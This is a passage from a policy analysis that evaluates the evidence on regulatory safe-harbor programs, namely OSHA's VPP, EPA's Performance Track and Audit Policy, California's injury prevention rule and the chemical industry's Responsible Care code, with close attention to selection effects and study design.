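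Other employees worried that sites relax once they have passed the first visit. GAO was also concerned that running a larger program left OSHA with fewer resources for workplaces outside it. The Inspector General found that by 2012 OSHA was at least six months late in re-evaluating 127 of the program's members, even after allowing for corrections to OSHA's records.

Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to write VPP into law. OSHA currently runs the program under a general clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 about encouraging employers to reduce hazards. A specific law would protect the program from a future administration that wanted to end it, but would also make the exemption harder to withdraw if better evidence showed it did harm.

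The exemption may not benefit many members much. The United States had about 8.6 million workplaces when GAO wrote its report. If inspectors made 86,000 visits a year, the average workplace would be inspected once a century. OSHA concentrates its programmed inspections on dangerous industries, so a chemical plant gains more from the exemption than an office does. Any cut in the number of inspectors reduces the benefit to both. A firm that expects no inspection has little reason to improve its controls to avoid one. It may still join for the recognition or for lower insurance premiums, which sites with few injuries can get most easily. The relief effect should also be small at sites that were unlikely to be inspected, since they lose little oversight.

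### A comparison that could measure the effect

GAO found in 2009 that OSHA had never compared injury rates at VPP workplaces with those at similar workplaces outside the program. Neither GAO nor the Inspector General cited a matched or causal study of VPP by anyone else. OSHA's evaluation for 2024 still relies on industry averages.

OSHA's backlog of applications could provide a useful comparison group. In fiscal year 2012, applicants in one region waited an average of 687 days for OSHA to begin processing their applications, compared with an average of about three months across all regions. A researcher could compare sites that joined quickly with similar sites that had applied but were still waiting. Both groups would have chosen to apply, which removes much of the difference in managers' commitment. The researcher would need to keep applicants that OSHA later rejected in both groups,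 since dropping them only from the waiting group would make that group look safer.

Such a study would mainly show what happens when OSHA grants the exemption and the title. A Star applicant must have its safety system working for a year before approval, so many of the waiting sites would already have adopted the controls. To measure the effect of the controls, a researcher would have to start several years earlier and compare sites that were only beginning to prepare with similar sites that never considered applying.

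## Comparisons with similar non-members: EPA's Performance Track

EPA modeled Performance Track on OSHA's VPP and made similar claims for it, describing its members as the nation's "top" environmental performers. The evidence on Performance Track is better, because researchers compared its members with rejected applicants and with similar facilities that had never applied. Members were unusually eager to deal with government and the public, but the researchers found little evidence that they polluted less than their peers.

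### What members promised and what they received

Performance Track ran from 2000 to 2009 and admitted 783 facilities. According to EPA's *Performance Track Origins and Endorsements*, the program's premise was that government should add new tools to its existing ones to protect the environment while cutting costs and encouraging new technology.

A facility had to meet four conditions to join. It needed an environmental management system, which is a compliance program that also sets goals for reducing pollution and waste. It needed a good legal record, with no environmental convictions in the past five years and no more than two significant violations in the past three. It had to show past improvements and choose goals, usually four, that went beyond what the law required. It also had to keep its neighbors informed and respond to their concerns.

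In return, EPA publicized members' achievements and made them a low priority for routine inspections. Some members could file certain air-pollution reports once a year instead of twice, or inspect their own waste equipment less often. EPA estimated in 2004 that lighter monitoring and greater flexibility would save members a total of about $700,000 over three years. Coglianese and Nash put the average saving at about $1,350 per facility per year, which is far too little to pay for a new management system.

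The inspection relief was also uneven, because states carry out most environmental inspections. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), only 11 of 57 states and territories had given members low priority for inspection. Federal inspections of members fell, but state inspections mostly did not. States had a reason not to cut inspections, since EPA judged their agencies partly by how many they carried out. The relief therefore probably had little effect in either direction, and Performance Track is more useful as evidence about which firms join such a program.

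### How EPA screened applicants

EPA admitted 75% of the 1,044 facilities that applied. A contractor checked each 29-page application for errors and omissions, and EPA staff searched enforcement records and consulted state officials. When an application fell short, they often helped the facility correct it. Nobody visited the facility before EPA admitted it.

Only 6% of the applications that failed did so because of problems with management systems. But when EPA visited 24 members in 2003, after their admission, it found that 15 had substandard systems. That share probably overstates the problem in the program as a whole, because EPA focused its visits on facilities whose systems no outsider had assessed. Still, all 15 had passed a review of their paperwork. EPA asked facilities with poor systems to withdraw, and in 2004 it began to require an independent assessment from every applicant.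 Problems then became less common.

EPA's screening did not compare applicants with other facilities in their industry. EPA had figures on water use, energy use and waste from the facilities that applied, but no matching figures from those that didn't. It could check that a facility met the entry conditions, but it couldn't tell whether the facility was a top performer.

### Did members pollute less?

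Most of the available comparisons use the Toxics Release Inventory, EPA's public record of toxic chemical releases reported by larger industrial facilities. Coglianese and Nash describe an analysis by Fei Yu of facilities that applied to Performance Track between June 2000 and February 2004. Admitted applicants released less than rejected ones, by an estimated total of about 850,000 pounds a year in one statistical model and about 3 million in two others, which used different adjustments and about half as much data.

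The gap in toxic releases between members and rejected applicants is almost entirely a selection effect, because the data ran from 1988 to 2002 and most of those years came before the program existed. EPA didn't use toxic releases as an entry condition, so its screening apparently picked cleaner facilities unintentionally. The gap was no longer statistically significant when Yu weighted the releases by risk or looked at water pollution instead. Rejected applicants are also easy to outperform, since the most common recorded reason for rejecting a facility was trouble with its legal compliance.

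Members compare less favorably on risk scores. EPA has a model that ranks facilities by the estimated danger of their toxic releases, based on the amount released, its toxicity, how the chemicals spread and how many people they reach. A consulting firm working for Coglianese and Nash looked up the 129 members that had rankings. If members had been typical of all ranked facilities, 25% of them would have fallen in each quarter of the ranking.

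| Quarter of all ranked facilities | Members, by pounds released | Members, by risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 21% | 20% |
| Second | 15% | 16% |
| Third | 22% | 36% |
| Highest | 43% | 29% |

By risk score, 64% of these members were in the more dangerous half. However, the model estimates the danger from a facility's total releases, without adjusting for its size, output or industry. Suppose one plant makes ten times as much as another and releases half as much per unit of product. If the chemicals and surroundings are the same, the larger plant will have five times the score despite being cleaner per unit. Members seem to have been large. In a survey by Coglianese and Nash, the median applicant had 450 workers, compared with a median of 252 at facilities that had never applied. A member could also score badly because of local winds or because it was in a city.

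The scores therefore can't show whether managers ran their facilities well. They are more relevant to deciding where to relax inspections, because the people near a plant are exposed to all of its releases, however efficient it is. EPA made every member a low priority for routine inspections, including those in the most dangerous quarter.

The EPA Office of Inspector General compared members with their industries. In a random sample of 40 members, 27 reported toxic releases, and 22 of those 27 released less than their industry's average in 2003. Of the 35 members that inspectors had visited in the previous five years, 13 had more compliance problems than average on at least one measure. The other five, including two chemical plants, had not been inspected in that period. EPA replied that the results confirmed "what we knew to be true", namely that members led their peers.

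Coglianese and Nash object that a facility can be better than average without being a top performer. The average is also a poor benchmark here. If nine plants in an industry each release 10,000 pounds of toxic chemicals and a tenth releases 910,000, the average is 100,000 pounds and nine of the ten plants are below it. Toxic releases are often concentrated like this, so 22 out of 27 may be an unremarkable result.

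The same problem probably makes members' legal records look worse than they were. If most facilities in an industry have no violations, a single notice puts a member above the average, and the auditors counted a member as worse if it exceeded the average on any one of several measures. The sample of 40 facilities was also small. The auditors gave a margin of error of 15 percentage points for the full sample, and it would be wider for the smaller groups.

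### Missed targets and "stretch goals"

Of the 40 sampled members, 30 had completed a three-year cycle of goals. Only two of those 30 had met every goal, and the other 28 had most commonly met half. The 40 members had improved on their starting points by an average of 16%, but five had got worse.

EPA replied to its Office of Inspector General that the facilities' goals were "stretch goals" meant to prompt extraordinary effort. It compared them to the ambitious earnings targets that companies announce and don't always reach. The 30 facilities had met or exceeded half of their 118 goals, which EPA considered a significant success.

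EPA was right that expelling members for missing their goals would have led them to choose easier ones. But EPA never defined how ambitious a goal had to be, so outsiders couldn't distinguish a hard goal that a facility had nearly reached from an easy one that it had neglected. Members also reported only on the goals they had chosen, so a plant that cut its water use but created more hazardous waste might report only the change in water use.

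Members might also have made many of the improvements anyway, because they often chose goals for energy, water and waste, where improvements save money. The auditors couldn't compare members' progress with non-members' because no law requires facilities to report on these matters. EPA said it was careful not to credit the program with all of the gains.

The auditors suggested that stricter standards would improve results by "weeding out" members that missed their goals. But as with VPP, removing weak members improves the average even if the remaining members do no better.

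### What set members apart

Coglianese and Nash investigated why some facilities joined and similar ones did not. They chose five members at random from the early joiners in one region, after excluding facilities that didn't report toxic releases and those owned by Johnson & Johnson, which was too involved in the program to be typical. They paired each member with a facility that had never applied, matching on industry, number of workers, legal record and local population. They then interviewed the environmental managers at all ten.

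The members and non-members had much in common. Toxic releases had fallen since the late 1980s at nine of the ten facilities, and the exception was a non-member. All ten had some form of environmental management system. Managers in both groups described similar pressure from customers, neighbors and regulators.

The difference was in attitudes inside the company. Managers at member facilities said that their bosses supported voluntary programs, and they described membership as a kind of advertising. One wanted to leave behind a "tainted past" of environmental problems. Managers at the other facilities cared about obeying the law and avoiding accidents but saw little use in official praise, and one said, "You just can't do everything."

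Five pairs are too few to establish how members differ in general. Coglianese and Nash also matched the facilities on their legal records, so they could hardly have found that members obeyed the law better. The interviews are more informative about whether the program led facilities to add controls. Managers often called joining an "easy decision" because they already had a management system and met most of the other requirements. The program can't have led those facilities to add many controls.

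Coglianese and Nash's broader survey received 678 responses, from facilities that had applied to Performance Track and from a random sample of facilities in four industries where the program had many members. The table shows some differences between applicants and facilities that had never applied. The figures are average ratings, except in the last row.

| Question | Applicants | Never applied |
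|---|---|---|
| Importance of government recognition | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| How often the facility seeks the views of community or environmental groups | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Importance of exemption from inspections | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Own environmental performance compared with others | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Active in another voluntary program | 75% | 31% |

Applicants valued recognition much more than other facilities did, but they did not value exemption from inspections any more highly. This fits EPA's own 2006 survey of members, in which regulatory benefits came last among twelve possible reasons for joining. In the theory described earlier, firms improve their controls to earn relief, but most Performance Track members seem to have wanted something else.

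Coglianese and Nash conclude that the program attracted "extroverts", which weren't necessarily environmental leaders. Applicants in their survey did rate their own performance higher than non-applicants rated theirs, and they said they went beyond the law in 4.7 of nine areas, compared with 3.4 for non-applicants. But a facility that values recognition may describe itself generously, and even those that never applied rated themselves well above average. Only 33% of the applicants and 21% of the random sample returned the questionnaire, so the respondents may not be typical either. The evidence shows that EPA had no good grounds for saying members were better than their peers, though they may have been.

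If Performance Track selected for facilities interested in public relations, its selection effect may have been smaller than skeptics of safe harbors usually assume, because that interest may have little to do with how much a facility pollutes.

### Why better rewards didn't bring more members

Lisa Jackson, who became head of EPA in 2009, ended the program that spring. A few months earlier she had called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value".

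Researchers at the RAND Corporation viewed the idea more favorably. In *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, Hassell, Clancy and colleagues (2010) judged that the program's concepts, design and implementation had had mixed success. They advised EPA to keep experimenting with voluntary programs, but to focus them tightly and find new ways to validate members' performance independently. They also thought EPA had weakened the program by dropping its plan for a second, more demanding level of membership. With only one level, facilities got the full benefits as soon as they were accepted, and EPA couldn't offer extra benefits to those that achieved more.

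Coglianese and Nash doubt that a better design would have made Performance Track much larger. EPA recruited energetically, but the program had only 547 members when it closed, less than 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 American facilities with environmental permits. Relaxing inspections at so few sites gives inspectors very little extra time for more dangerous ones.

They explain the low numbers by a "participation paradox," in which EPA's voluntary programs with the largest rewards tend to have the fewest members. Members of Congress and environmental groups are watching, so an agency worries about rewarding an undeserving firm and makes entry stricter as the reward grows. Firms seem to be more sensitive to the burden of joining than to the reward, so fewer apply.

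| EPA program | What a participant had to do | What it received | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Write a letter promising to cut releases of at least one of 17 chemicals | A certificate | Nearly 1,300 companies |
| Performance Track | Complete a long application, run a management system and set goals | Recognition and modest relief | 547 facilities at closure |
| Project XL | Negotiate an agreement with EPA and community groups | Waivers of specific rules | About 50 projects |

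Intel's agreement under Project XL took 100 meetings of four to six hours each. By contrast, up to 40% of the companies in 33/50 received their certificates even though EPA couldn't tell from their letters how much they had promised to cut. A program this easy to join can grow quickly, but a regulator learns little about a firm from its membership, as with WasteWise.

The benefits of Performance Track membership were politically contested. An association of state environmental agencies urged EPA to give Performance Track members better incentives, and sooner (ECOS 2005). EPA proposed larger benefits in August 2005. Two advocacy groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Integrity Project, objected that the program's entry conditions were too weak to justify them. In the end, EPA added only modest benefits, such as letting some members apply to inspect their hazardous-waste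 tanks monthly instead of daily or weekly.

Coglianese and Nash also rated 29 EPA partnership programs on a three-point scale for strictness of entry and for benefits. SunWise, which distributed information about sun protection, had about 13,000 members. Sustainable Futures, which required days of training and offered chemical companies faster regulatory review, had eight. This is weak evidence by itself, because far more organizations can use information about sun protection than can develop a new chemical. State programs with several levels of membership allow a fairer comparison, since all the levels draw on much the same facilities. In those programs too, the easiest level generally had the most members and the strictest had the fewest.

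The paradox is less of an obstacle if the entry test is an effective signal, one that burdens careful firms much less than careless ones. Hundreds of hours of meetings burden both alike, but an independent assessment of a management system should add little burden at a facility where the system already works. Applications to Performance Track didn't fall when EPA added that requirement in 2004. The program received 94 in 2003, 95 in 2004 and 115 in 2005.

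## Studies that follow firms over time: disclosure in return for lower penalties

EPA's Audit Policy lowers penalties for firms that admit they broke the law. Researchers have followed facilities for several years before and after such admissions and compared them with similar facilities that disclosed nothing. These studies include the best evidence that a safe harbor can reduce harm, but most disclosures concerned paperwork and very few facilities took part.

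### What a facility had to do and what EPA waived

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) lists nine conditions for full relief. The facility had to find the violation through an environmental audit or another systematic check of its own compliance that no law, permit or settlement required. It had to tell EPA within 21 days, and before EPA announced an inspection or anyone gave notice of a lawsuit. It then had to correct the violation and repair any damage, usually within 60 days, take steps to prevent a repeat, and cooperate with EPA.

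The policy excluded violations that caused serious harm or imminent danger and those that broke an earlier order or settlement. It also excluded any that closely resembled a violation at the same facility in the past three years, or at the parent company's other facilities in the past five.

Environmental penalties have one part that punishes the firm and another that recovers what the firm saved by breaking the law. EPA waived the whole punitive part if the facility met all nine conditions, and 75% of it if the facility met every condition except finding the violation systematically. The facility still had to pay back its savings. A plant that had skipped several months of waste sampling, for example, owed what the sampling would have cost, so it gained nothing by breaking the rule on purpose and confessing later. EPA also agreed not to recommend criminal prosecution of facilities that acted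 in good faith, as long as no actual harm had occurred.

### Why disclosure is a costlier signal than joining a club

Toffel and Short identify two burdens of disclosure that a firm doesn't face when it joins a club such as WasteWise. The firm must pay for continuing audits, and disclosing a violation may attract regulators' attention. A former EPA lawyer told them that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a red flag. One EPA inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed, but another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. A careless firm has more to fear from further scrutiny, so it should be less willing to disclose.

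The first cost may be smaller than it seems. Stafford noted in her 2005 study that facilities didn't have to tell EPA about their audit programs in advance. A firm that found a violation by chance could still have three-quarters of the punitive penalty waived. Some firms could therefore disclose without having built much of a compliance program.

Even so, most voluntary programs required less of participants. Toffel and Short cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides, which concluded that participants in voluntary environmental programs did not improve more than non-participants.

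### The fall in accidental releases

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short studied those subject to the Clean Air Act. They compared each discloser with non-disclosers in the same industry that had an identical inspection and enforcement record over the previous two years, and dropped disclosers without a match. This left 688 disclosers and 19,298 non-disclosers, which they followed from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

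They measured harm by the number of "one-time releases" each year at facilities that had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory. These are releases outside normal production, such as those from a ruptured tank or a fire. EPA's definition also includes releases from floods, which an audit can't prevent, and from cleanup work, which an audit might increase. Including these probably makes the measure less sensitive to better controls.

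The count also does not measure the size of a release. A New Jersey regulator told Toffel and Short that the barrier around a storage tank must be large enough to contain a spill, and that maintaining it can keep chemicals from spreading. If an audit led a plant to repair such a barrier, a later spill might do much less harm, but the count would be the same.

Before disclosure, facilities in the sample averaged 1.7 one-time releases a year. Afterward, the facilities that disclosed had 20% fewer releases than expected based on the comparison facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year. Their odds of having any release in a given year fell by 43%. These difference-in-differences estimates also adjust for changes in output and employment.

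### Clean records and poor records

Toffel and Short then divided the facilities by past compliance. They counted a record as clean if regulators had cited no violation and taken no enforcement action in the year of disclosure or the two years before it. They compared disclosers with clean records only with non-disclosers that also had clean records, and did the same for facilities with poor records.

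| Change after disclosure, relative to non-disclosers | All facilities | Clean records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases per year | −20% | −23% | −7% (not significant) |
| Odds of any accidental release in a year | −43% | −45% | −7% (not significant) |
| Inspections per year | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

At facilities with clean records, releases fell even though inspectors came less often. If the comparison is sound, better controls prevented more releases than lighter oversight caused. At facilities with poor records, inspectors came about as often as before, so a loss of oversight can't explain why those facilities didn't clearly improve. More likely, their audits were cosmetic or incompetent, or audits alone couldn't solve their problems.

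The contrast between the groups is less certain than the average result. If disclosure had the same effect on both, chance would produce a difference in releases this large about 6% of the time. Facilities with poor records may have improved a little. A clean record can also mean that inspectors seldom visited, so some of the "clean" facilities may have had undiscovered violations.

Toffel and Short published a revised version in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2011, with an abstract more favorable to the policy. In it, they report that firms that disclosed improved both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance, and they conclude that the reduced scrutiny of these firms was warranted. The abstract does not distinguish firms by past record, a distinction that was prominent in 2008. The finding on compliance is harder to interpret than the one on environmental performance,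 because these firms also had fewer inspections.

The distinction by past record still deserves weight, because Short and Toffel found a similar pattern in another study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which examined which firms kept their commitments to police themselves. Firms with poor compliance records did so less often. Commitments were kept more often when regulators watched the firms closely, and when no explicit threat of punishment had prompted the commitment.

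The findings on surveillance and threats can be reconciled, because a firm can respond differently to the two. Regular inspections give a company a continuing reason to maintain its controls, but a company that commits to audits because a regulator has just threatened it may mainly want the threat to go away, and may lose interest once it does. Reducing inspections is therefore a risky reward, because surveillance seems to be part of what makes self-policing work. The average discloser improved despite a 17% reduction in inspections, but that doesn't show what would happen if inspections stopped.

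### Which facilities received fewer inspections

EPA never promised to inspect disclosing facilities less often. Its formal position was that audits do not replace inspections, although it said that a good compliance history could lower a facility's priority. The reduction that Toffel and Short found was therefore at regulators' discretion. Regulators seem to have used that discretion well, because they inspected facilities less often if they improved and kept monitoring those that didn't.

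Stafford found a different pattern at facilities that handle hazardous waste. Of about 630,000 facilities, 325 had disclosed any environmental violation in 2001, and she estimated that disclosure cut their chances of being inspected in 2002 by four-fifths on average. The table shows her estimates for a representative facility of each kind. In the table, a poor record means at least one detected violation from 1997 to 2001.

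| Record | Chance of inspection without disclosure | Chance after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| Poor | 15.33% | 0.08% |

According to these figures, one disclosure was enough to make inspectors treat a facility with a poor record like one with a clean record. Stafford explains this with a model in which regulators keep a list of facilities to target and remove some of those that disclose. A facility could then disclose a minor violation and commit more serious ones during the "enforcement holiday" that followed.

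If Stafford's pattern held generally, the kind of facility that showed no clear improvement in Toffel and Short's study would get the largest reduction in inspections. Both studies may be right, because they cover different laws and periods. Stafford looked only at the following year, while Toffel and Short followed facilities for up to five years. An inspector might skip one visit to a firm that had just disclosed a violation but not trust it for long.

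Stafford's estimate also depends on an assumption that her earlier work calls into question. Firms that disclose differ from other firms in ways that also affect inspections. To isolate the effect of disclosure, she used state laws that protect firms from penalties for violations they disclose. This works if the laws encourage disclosure but don't directly affect inspections. She found no sign in the 2007 data that they affected inspections, but in 2005 she had reported that such laws were associated with a higher chance of inspection among large producers and handlers of hazardous waste. When she limited the 2007 analysis to large producers, the laws no longer clearly predicted disclosure, and the evidence that disclosure led to fewer inspections became much weaker.

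The matched comparison is therefore more convincing about who received relief. Neither study suggests that the policy freed many inspectors for work elsewhere. In 2001, EPA and the states inspected roughly 19,000 facilities, about 3% of those in Stafford's 2007 paper. Even if each of the 325 disclosing facilities would otherwise have had a 15% chance of an inspection, skipping them all would have saved about 50 inspections, less than 0.3% of the total.

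### What firms disclosed

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined cases from 1994 to 1999 in EPA's public file of Audit Policy settlements. According to Stafford, more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. Typically, the firm had failed to submit a report. Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines for these violations, before any discount, with the fines for violations EPA had found itself, and concluded that the disclosed ones were less serious.

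A missing report can matter, for example if local officials don't know that a plant stores a large quantity of a toxic chemical. Some firms disclosed more direct dangers, such as sending hazardous waste to an unauthorized site or failing to install required pollution controls. The public file was also incomplete. Stafford found that only seven of the 31 disclosure cases listed on one EPA regional office's website were in the file. The share of serious violations among all disclosures could therefore have been higher or lower than Pfaff and Sanchirico found.

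The policy's terms give firms a reason to disclose mainly minor violations. Suppose a plant saved $500 by not filing a report, and EPA would normally fine it that amount plus $20,000 as punishment. If the plant discloses and meets all the conditions, it pays $500 instead of $20,500. Another plant saved $300,000 by not installing a filter and would face the same $20,000 punishment on top. Disclosure reduces its fine only from $320,000 to $300,000. If EPA is unlikely to find the missing filter, the second plant will do better by staying silent. EPA can't easily fix this by also waiving the part of the fine that recovers the savings, because firms could then profit from breaking the law.

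Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that some firms might also disclose minor violations as "red herrings", to discourage inspections or distract regulators from worse problems. Stafford estimated a large reduction in inspections, which would make this tactic worthwhile but doesn't prove that firms used it. A well-run firm with few serious violations would also disclose mostly minor ones.

Filing overdue reports prevents few chemical spills, so if the policy caused the fall in accidental releases, it was probably because the audits also uncovered problems such as loose valves and untrained staff. Firms could fix these problems without telling EPA, and many wouldn't have been violations at all. The number and seriousness of disclosures are therefore poor measures of the policy's effect and could overstate or understate it.

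### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

The models of self-reporting described earlier predict that firms will confess only if they might otherwise get caught. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose after inspections and enforcement actions. But a 2006 study compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 chosen at random from the thousands that EPA had caught violating federal environmental law in the same period. It found that large companies used the policy more than small ones did, but past inspections and enforcement actions made no detectable difference to whether companies used it.

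The choice of comparison group may explain the conflict. EPA discovers many violations through inspections, so the companies it caught had probably been inspected more often than a typical company. If inspections make firms more likely both to get caught and to disclose, the firms that disclosed and the firms that were caught could have similar inspection histories, which would hide the effect of inspections on disclosure. The 2006 study is better evidence on why some violators disclose while others get caught than on what would happen if EPA inspected less.

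Stafford avoided this problem by comparing disclosers with all regulated hazardous-waste facilities. Facilities that inspectors had visited more often over the previous five years were more likely to disclose, and those they had not visited in that time were less likely to. An inspection in the same year made no clear difference. This suggests that firms respond to their general expectation of being inspected.

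Her comparison has a weakness too. A facility can disclose a violation only if it has one, and complicated plants with many permits probably have more inspections and more violations. Some of the link between inspections and disclosure may therefore reflect the kind of plant rather than an effect of inspections. Overall, the evidence suggests that inspections encourage disclosure, though it doesn't show by how much. If they do, an agency can't rely on disclosures to replace inspections.

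### Violations among all facilities

A self-policing policy can also affect firms that never disclose anything. Some may start auditing and correct what they find, while others may take fewer precautions, as in Stafford's model. Toffel and Short's comparison would miss both effects, but Stafford looked for them in her 2005 study. She followed about 9,500 large producers and handlers of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001 and estimated how federal and state policies changed the chance of a violation.

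States had adopted three main kinds of policy. Audit privilege keeps a firm's audit results out of court. Immunity protects the firm from penalties for violations it discloses after an audit. State self-policing policies reduce penalties for disclosed violations, generally without requiring an audit. The table shows estimates for a representative facility, with each policy added to those above it.

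| Policies in force | Chance of inspection in a year | Chance of a violation in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| Plus state audit privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Plus state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| Plus state self-policing policy | 22% | 12% |

The estimated three-point fall under the federal policy is weak evidence. The policy had no statistically significant effect on violations across most of the country, though violations became more likely in one of EPA's ten regions and less likely in another. The policy also began everywhere at about the same time, so there were no unaffected facilities for comparison, and other changes in the late 1990s could have caused the fall.

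The state results are more persuasive, because states adopted their policies at different times and some never did. Violations fell in states with self-policing policies even though inspections fell too. But inspectors can find violations only at the places they visit. Stafford's model corrects for this, though the correction depends on assumptions about how regulators choose which facilities to inspect. States that adopted these policies may also have been improving their environmental programs in other ways.

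Her results give little support to critics' fear that lower penalties would lead to widespread neglect, but they also don't show that the federal policy made hazardous-waste facilities noticeably more compliant.

### Selection problems that remain

The strongest evidence for the Audit Policy is still Toffel and Short's comparison of accidental releases, but their matching couldn't account for why a facility disclosed when it did. A company that has just bought a plant may disclose its old violations and replace its old tanks in the same year, and any drop in releases due to the new tanks would then look like an effect of the policy.

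Parent companies often made the decision to disclose. EPA listed 431 separate disclosures for 2001, covering at least 1,158 facilities. A new company-wide safety effort could therefore have produced both the disclosures and the fall in releases at many plants at once. The 688 facilities in the matched sample also probably represent far fewer independent decisions, so chance may have affected the results more than it would with 688 unrelated plants.

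Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in the OSHA data. A bad spill might prompt an audit and a disclosure, but releases followed similar trends before disclosure, so a sudden rise is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Facilities report their own releases, but errors in those reports probably make the reduction look smaller than it was. Facilities often disclosed that they had failed to report toxic emissions. A facility that started keeping better records should have reported more releases afterward, but these facilities reported fewer.

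The results also apply to a narrow group. Most of the facilities that used the policy were not in the matched sample, either because the Clean Air Act didn't cover them or because they had no exact match. Only some of the facilities in the sample had to report toxic releases. Use of the policy was also rare, with about one in a thousand EPA-regulated facilities disclosing a violation in 2001.

EPA's own evaluation was much weaker. In 1999 the agency published a survey of a small number of companies that had used the policy, most of which were satisfied with it. In 2008, as EPA was adding incentives and testing electronic disclosure, the Society of Environmental Journalists noted that apparently no one had publicly evaluated the policy's overall effectiveness for at least eight years. It suggested asking whether the policy worked better than hiring more inspectors. The 2008 matched study and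 Stafford's two studies don't answer that question, and their data end by 2003.

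## Studies of what internal controls achieve without any relief

The programs discussed so far offered firms lighter treatment in return for better controls, so studies of their members can't easily separate the effect of the controls from that of the lighter treatment. Other programs require or encourage similar controls without relaxing legal oversight. California fines employers that lack a safety program, the chemical industry's trade association made a safety and pollution code a condition of membership, and private bodies certify firms whose safety systems pass an audit. Any change in harm at these firms should therefore mostly reflect the effect of the controls.

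In the more favorable studies, injuries fell by roughly 10% to 20%, usually where somebody outside the firm checked what it did in practice. Where firms only had to produce a document or assess themselves, harm generally didn't fall, although one study found fewer accidents under the chemical industry's code.

### California's mandatory safety programs

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to run an injury and illness prevention program. Employers must put someone in charge, look for and correct hazards, investigate injuries and train workers. OSHA expects much the same of VPP members, but in California these steps earn no exemption. Inspectors check the program at almost every visit and still look for hazards such as unguarded machines.

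Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues studied the rule's effects for RAND in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2011). Inspectors cited employers for violating the rule in about a quarter of inspections. Most of those citations were only for violating the general requirement to have a program, usually because the employer had no written program. Inspectors cited a specific failure, such as not training workers or not investigating injuries, in only about 5% of inspections.

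Specific failures were probably more common than that. State officials told the researchers that inspectors often asked to see the written program and went no further. "You either have your piece of paper or you don't," one said. Employers could buy a ready-made program with little or no thought. The agency also had a policy of citing specific failures only if at least one was serious, which gave inspectors little reason to investigate. A citation for a specific failure therefore usually meant an inspector had looked beyond the document and found a real problem.

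Mendeloff and colleagues measured how injury rates changed from the year before an inspection to the two years after it. They compared workplaces that received each kind of citation with other inspected workplaces, so any general benefit of an inspection should appear in both groups. They analyzed accident investigations separately, because a serious accident may lead managers to improve safety regardless of what the inspector cites. The table converts their log-scale estimates into percentages.

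| What the inspector cited | Change in injury rate, 475 inspections not prompted by an accident | Change in injury rate, 441 accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| No written program | +16% (not significant) | +9% (not significant) |
| Any specific failure | −20% | −10% (not significant) |
| Failure to train workers | −36% | −24% |

The study reports its main result, the 20% fall after a citation for any specific failure, as 22% in some places and 26% in others. If citations had no effect, chance would produce each of the three unmarked results about 7% or 8% of the time, so all three miss the usual 5% standard. The researchers also repeated the analysis with workers' compensation records and found no effect. Officials thought about a quarter of the required reports were missing from those records, but the failure to confirm the result still weakens it.

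The fall in injuries may also overstate what the controls achieved. Workplaces that inspectors cited for failing to train workers had worse injury rates beforehand, so regression to the mean could explain some of their improvement. Failures to train also brought the largest fines. The researchers adjusted for whether an employer paid a penalty, but apparently not for its size, so part of the fall may reflect fear of another fine rather than better training. But some employers may have started to record injuries more carefully after a citation, which would hide some of the benefit.

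The absence of a written program was a surprisingly poor indicator of injuries. In two of the three data sets, employers without one had better past injury records than those that complied with the rule. Those records may be misleading, because more than half of the citations for lacking a program went to workplaces with fewer than 20 workers, which tend to underreport injuries. These workplaces also had about twice as many safety violations as others. Whether or not the records were accurate, making these employers write a program had no detectable benefit.

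The rule had no clear effect on the state as a whole. California's death rate did not improve relative to other states' rates after 1991. Its injury rate fell sharply after 1992, but the state cut workers' compensation benefits in 1993, which gave workers less reason to report injuries. Comparing injury rates between states can also be misleading. In 1998 the chair of a US Senate committee asked OSHA why Washington, Hawaii and California had some of the nation's highest injury rates if their mandatory safety programs worked. All three also had some of the lowest death rates, which suggests that employers there reported more of their injuries.

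Weak enforcement probably limited the rule's effect. The median fine for having no written program was $140, and even in manufacturing the chance of an inspection never exceeded 5% a year. Newly inspected workplaces were no more likely to have a written program in 2005 than a decade earlier.

Using the 26% figure, Mendeloff and colleagues estimated that citations for specific failures prevented 36 to 120 injuries a year at about 125 workplaces in the industries they studied. The estimate leaves out the employers, possibly thousands of them, that trained workers and fixed hazards without being told to.

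The researchers suggested copying British inspectors, who still look for hazards but, when they find one, ask managers how their safety program allowed it. An employer with a ready-made document would struggle to answer. Inspections would probably take longer, so the agency would have to do fewer.

### The chemical industry's code

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Each firm set its own targets and reported its progress once a year.

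King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, noted that a firm could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. The association had never expelled a member for neglecting the codes. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's toxic releases by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the result with what they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, whereas skeptics expect safe harbors to attract the cleaner firms. Large, well-known firms also joined more often, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better public image.

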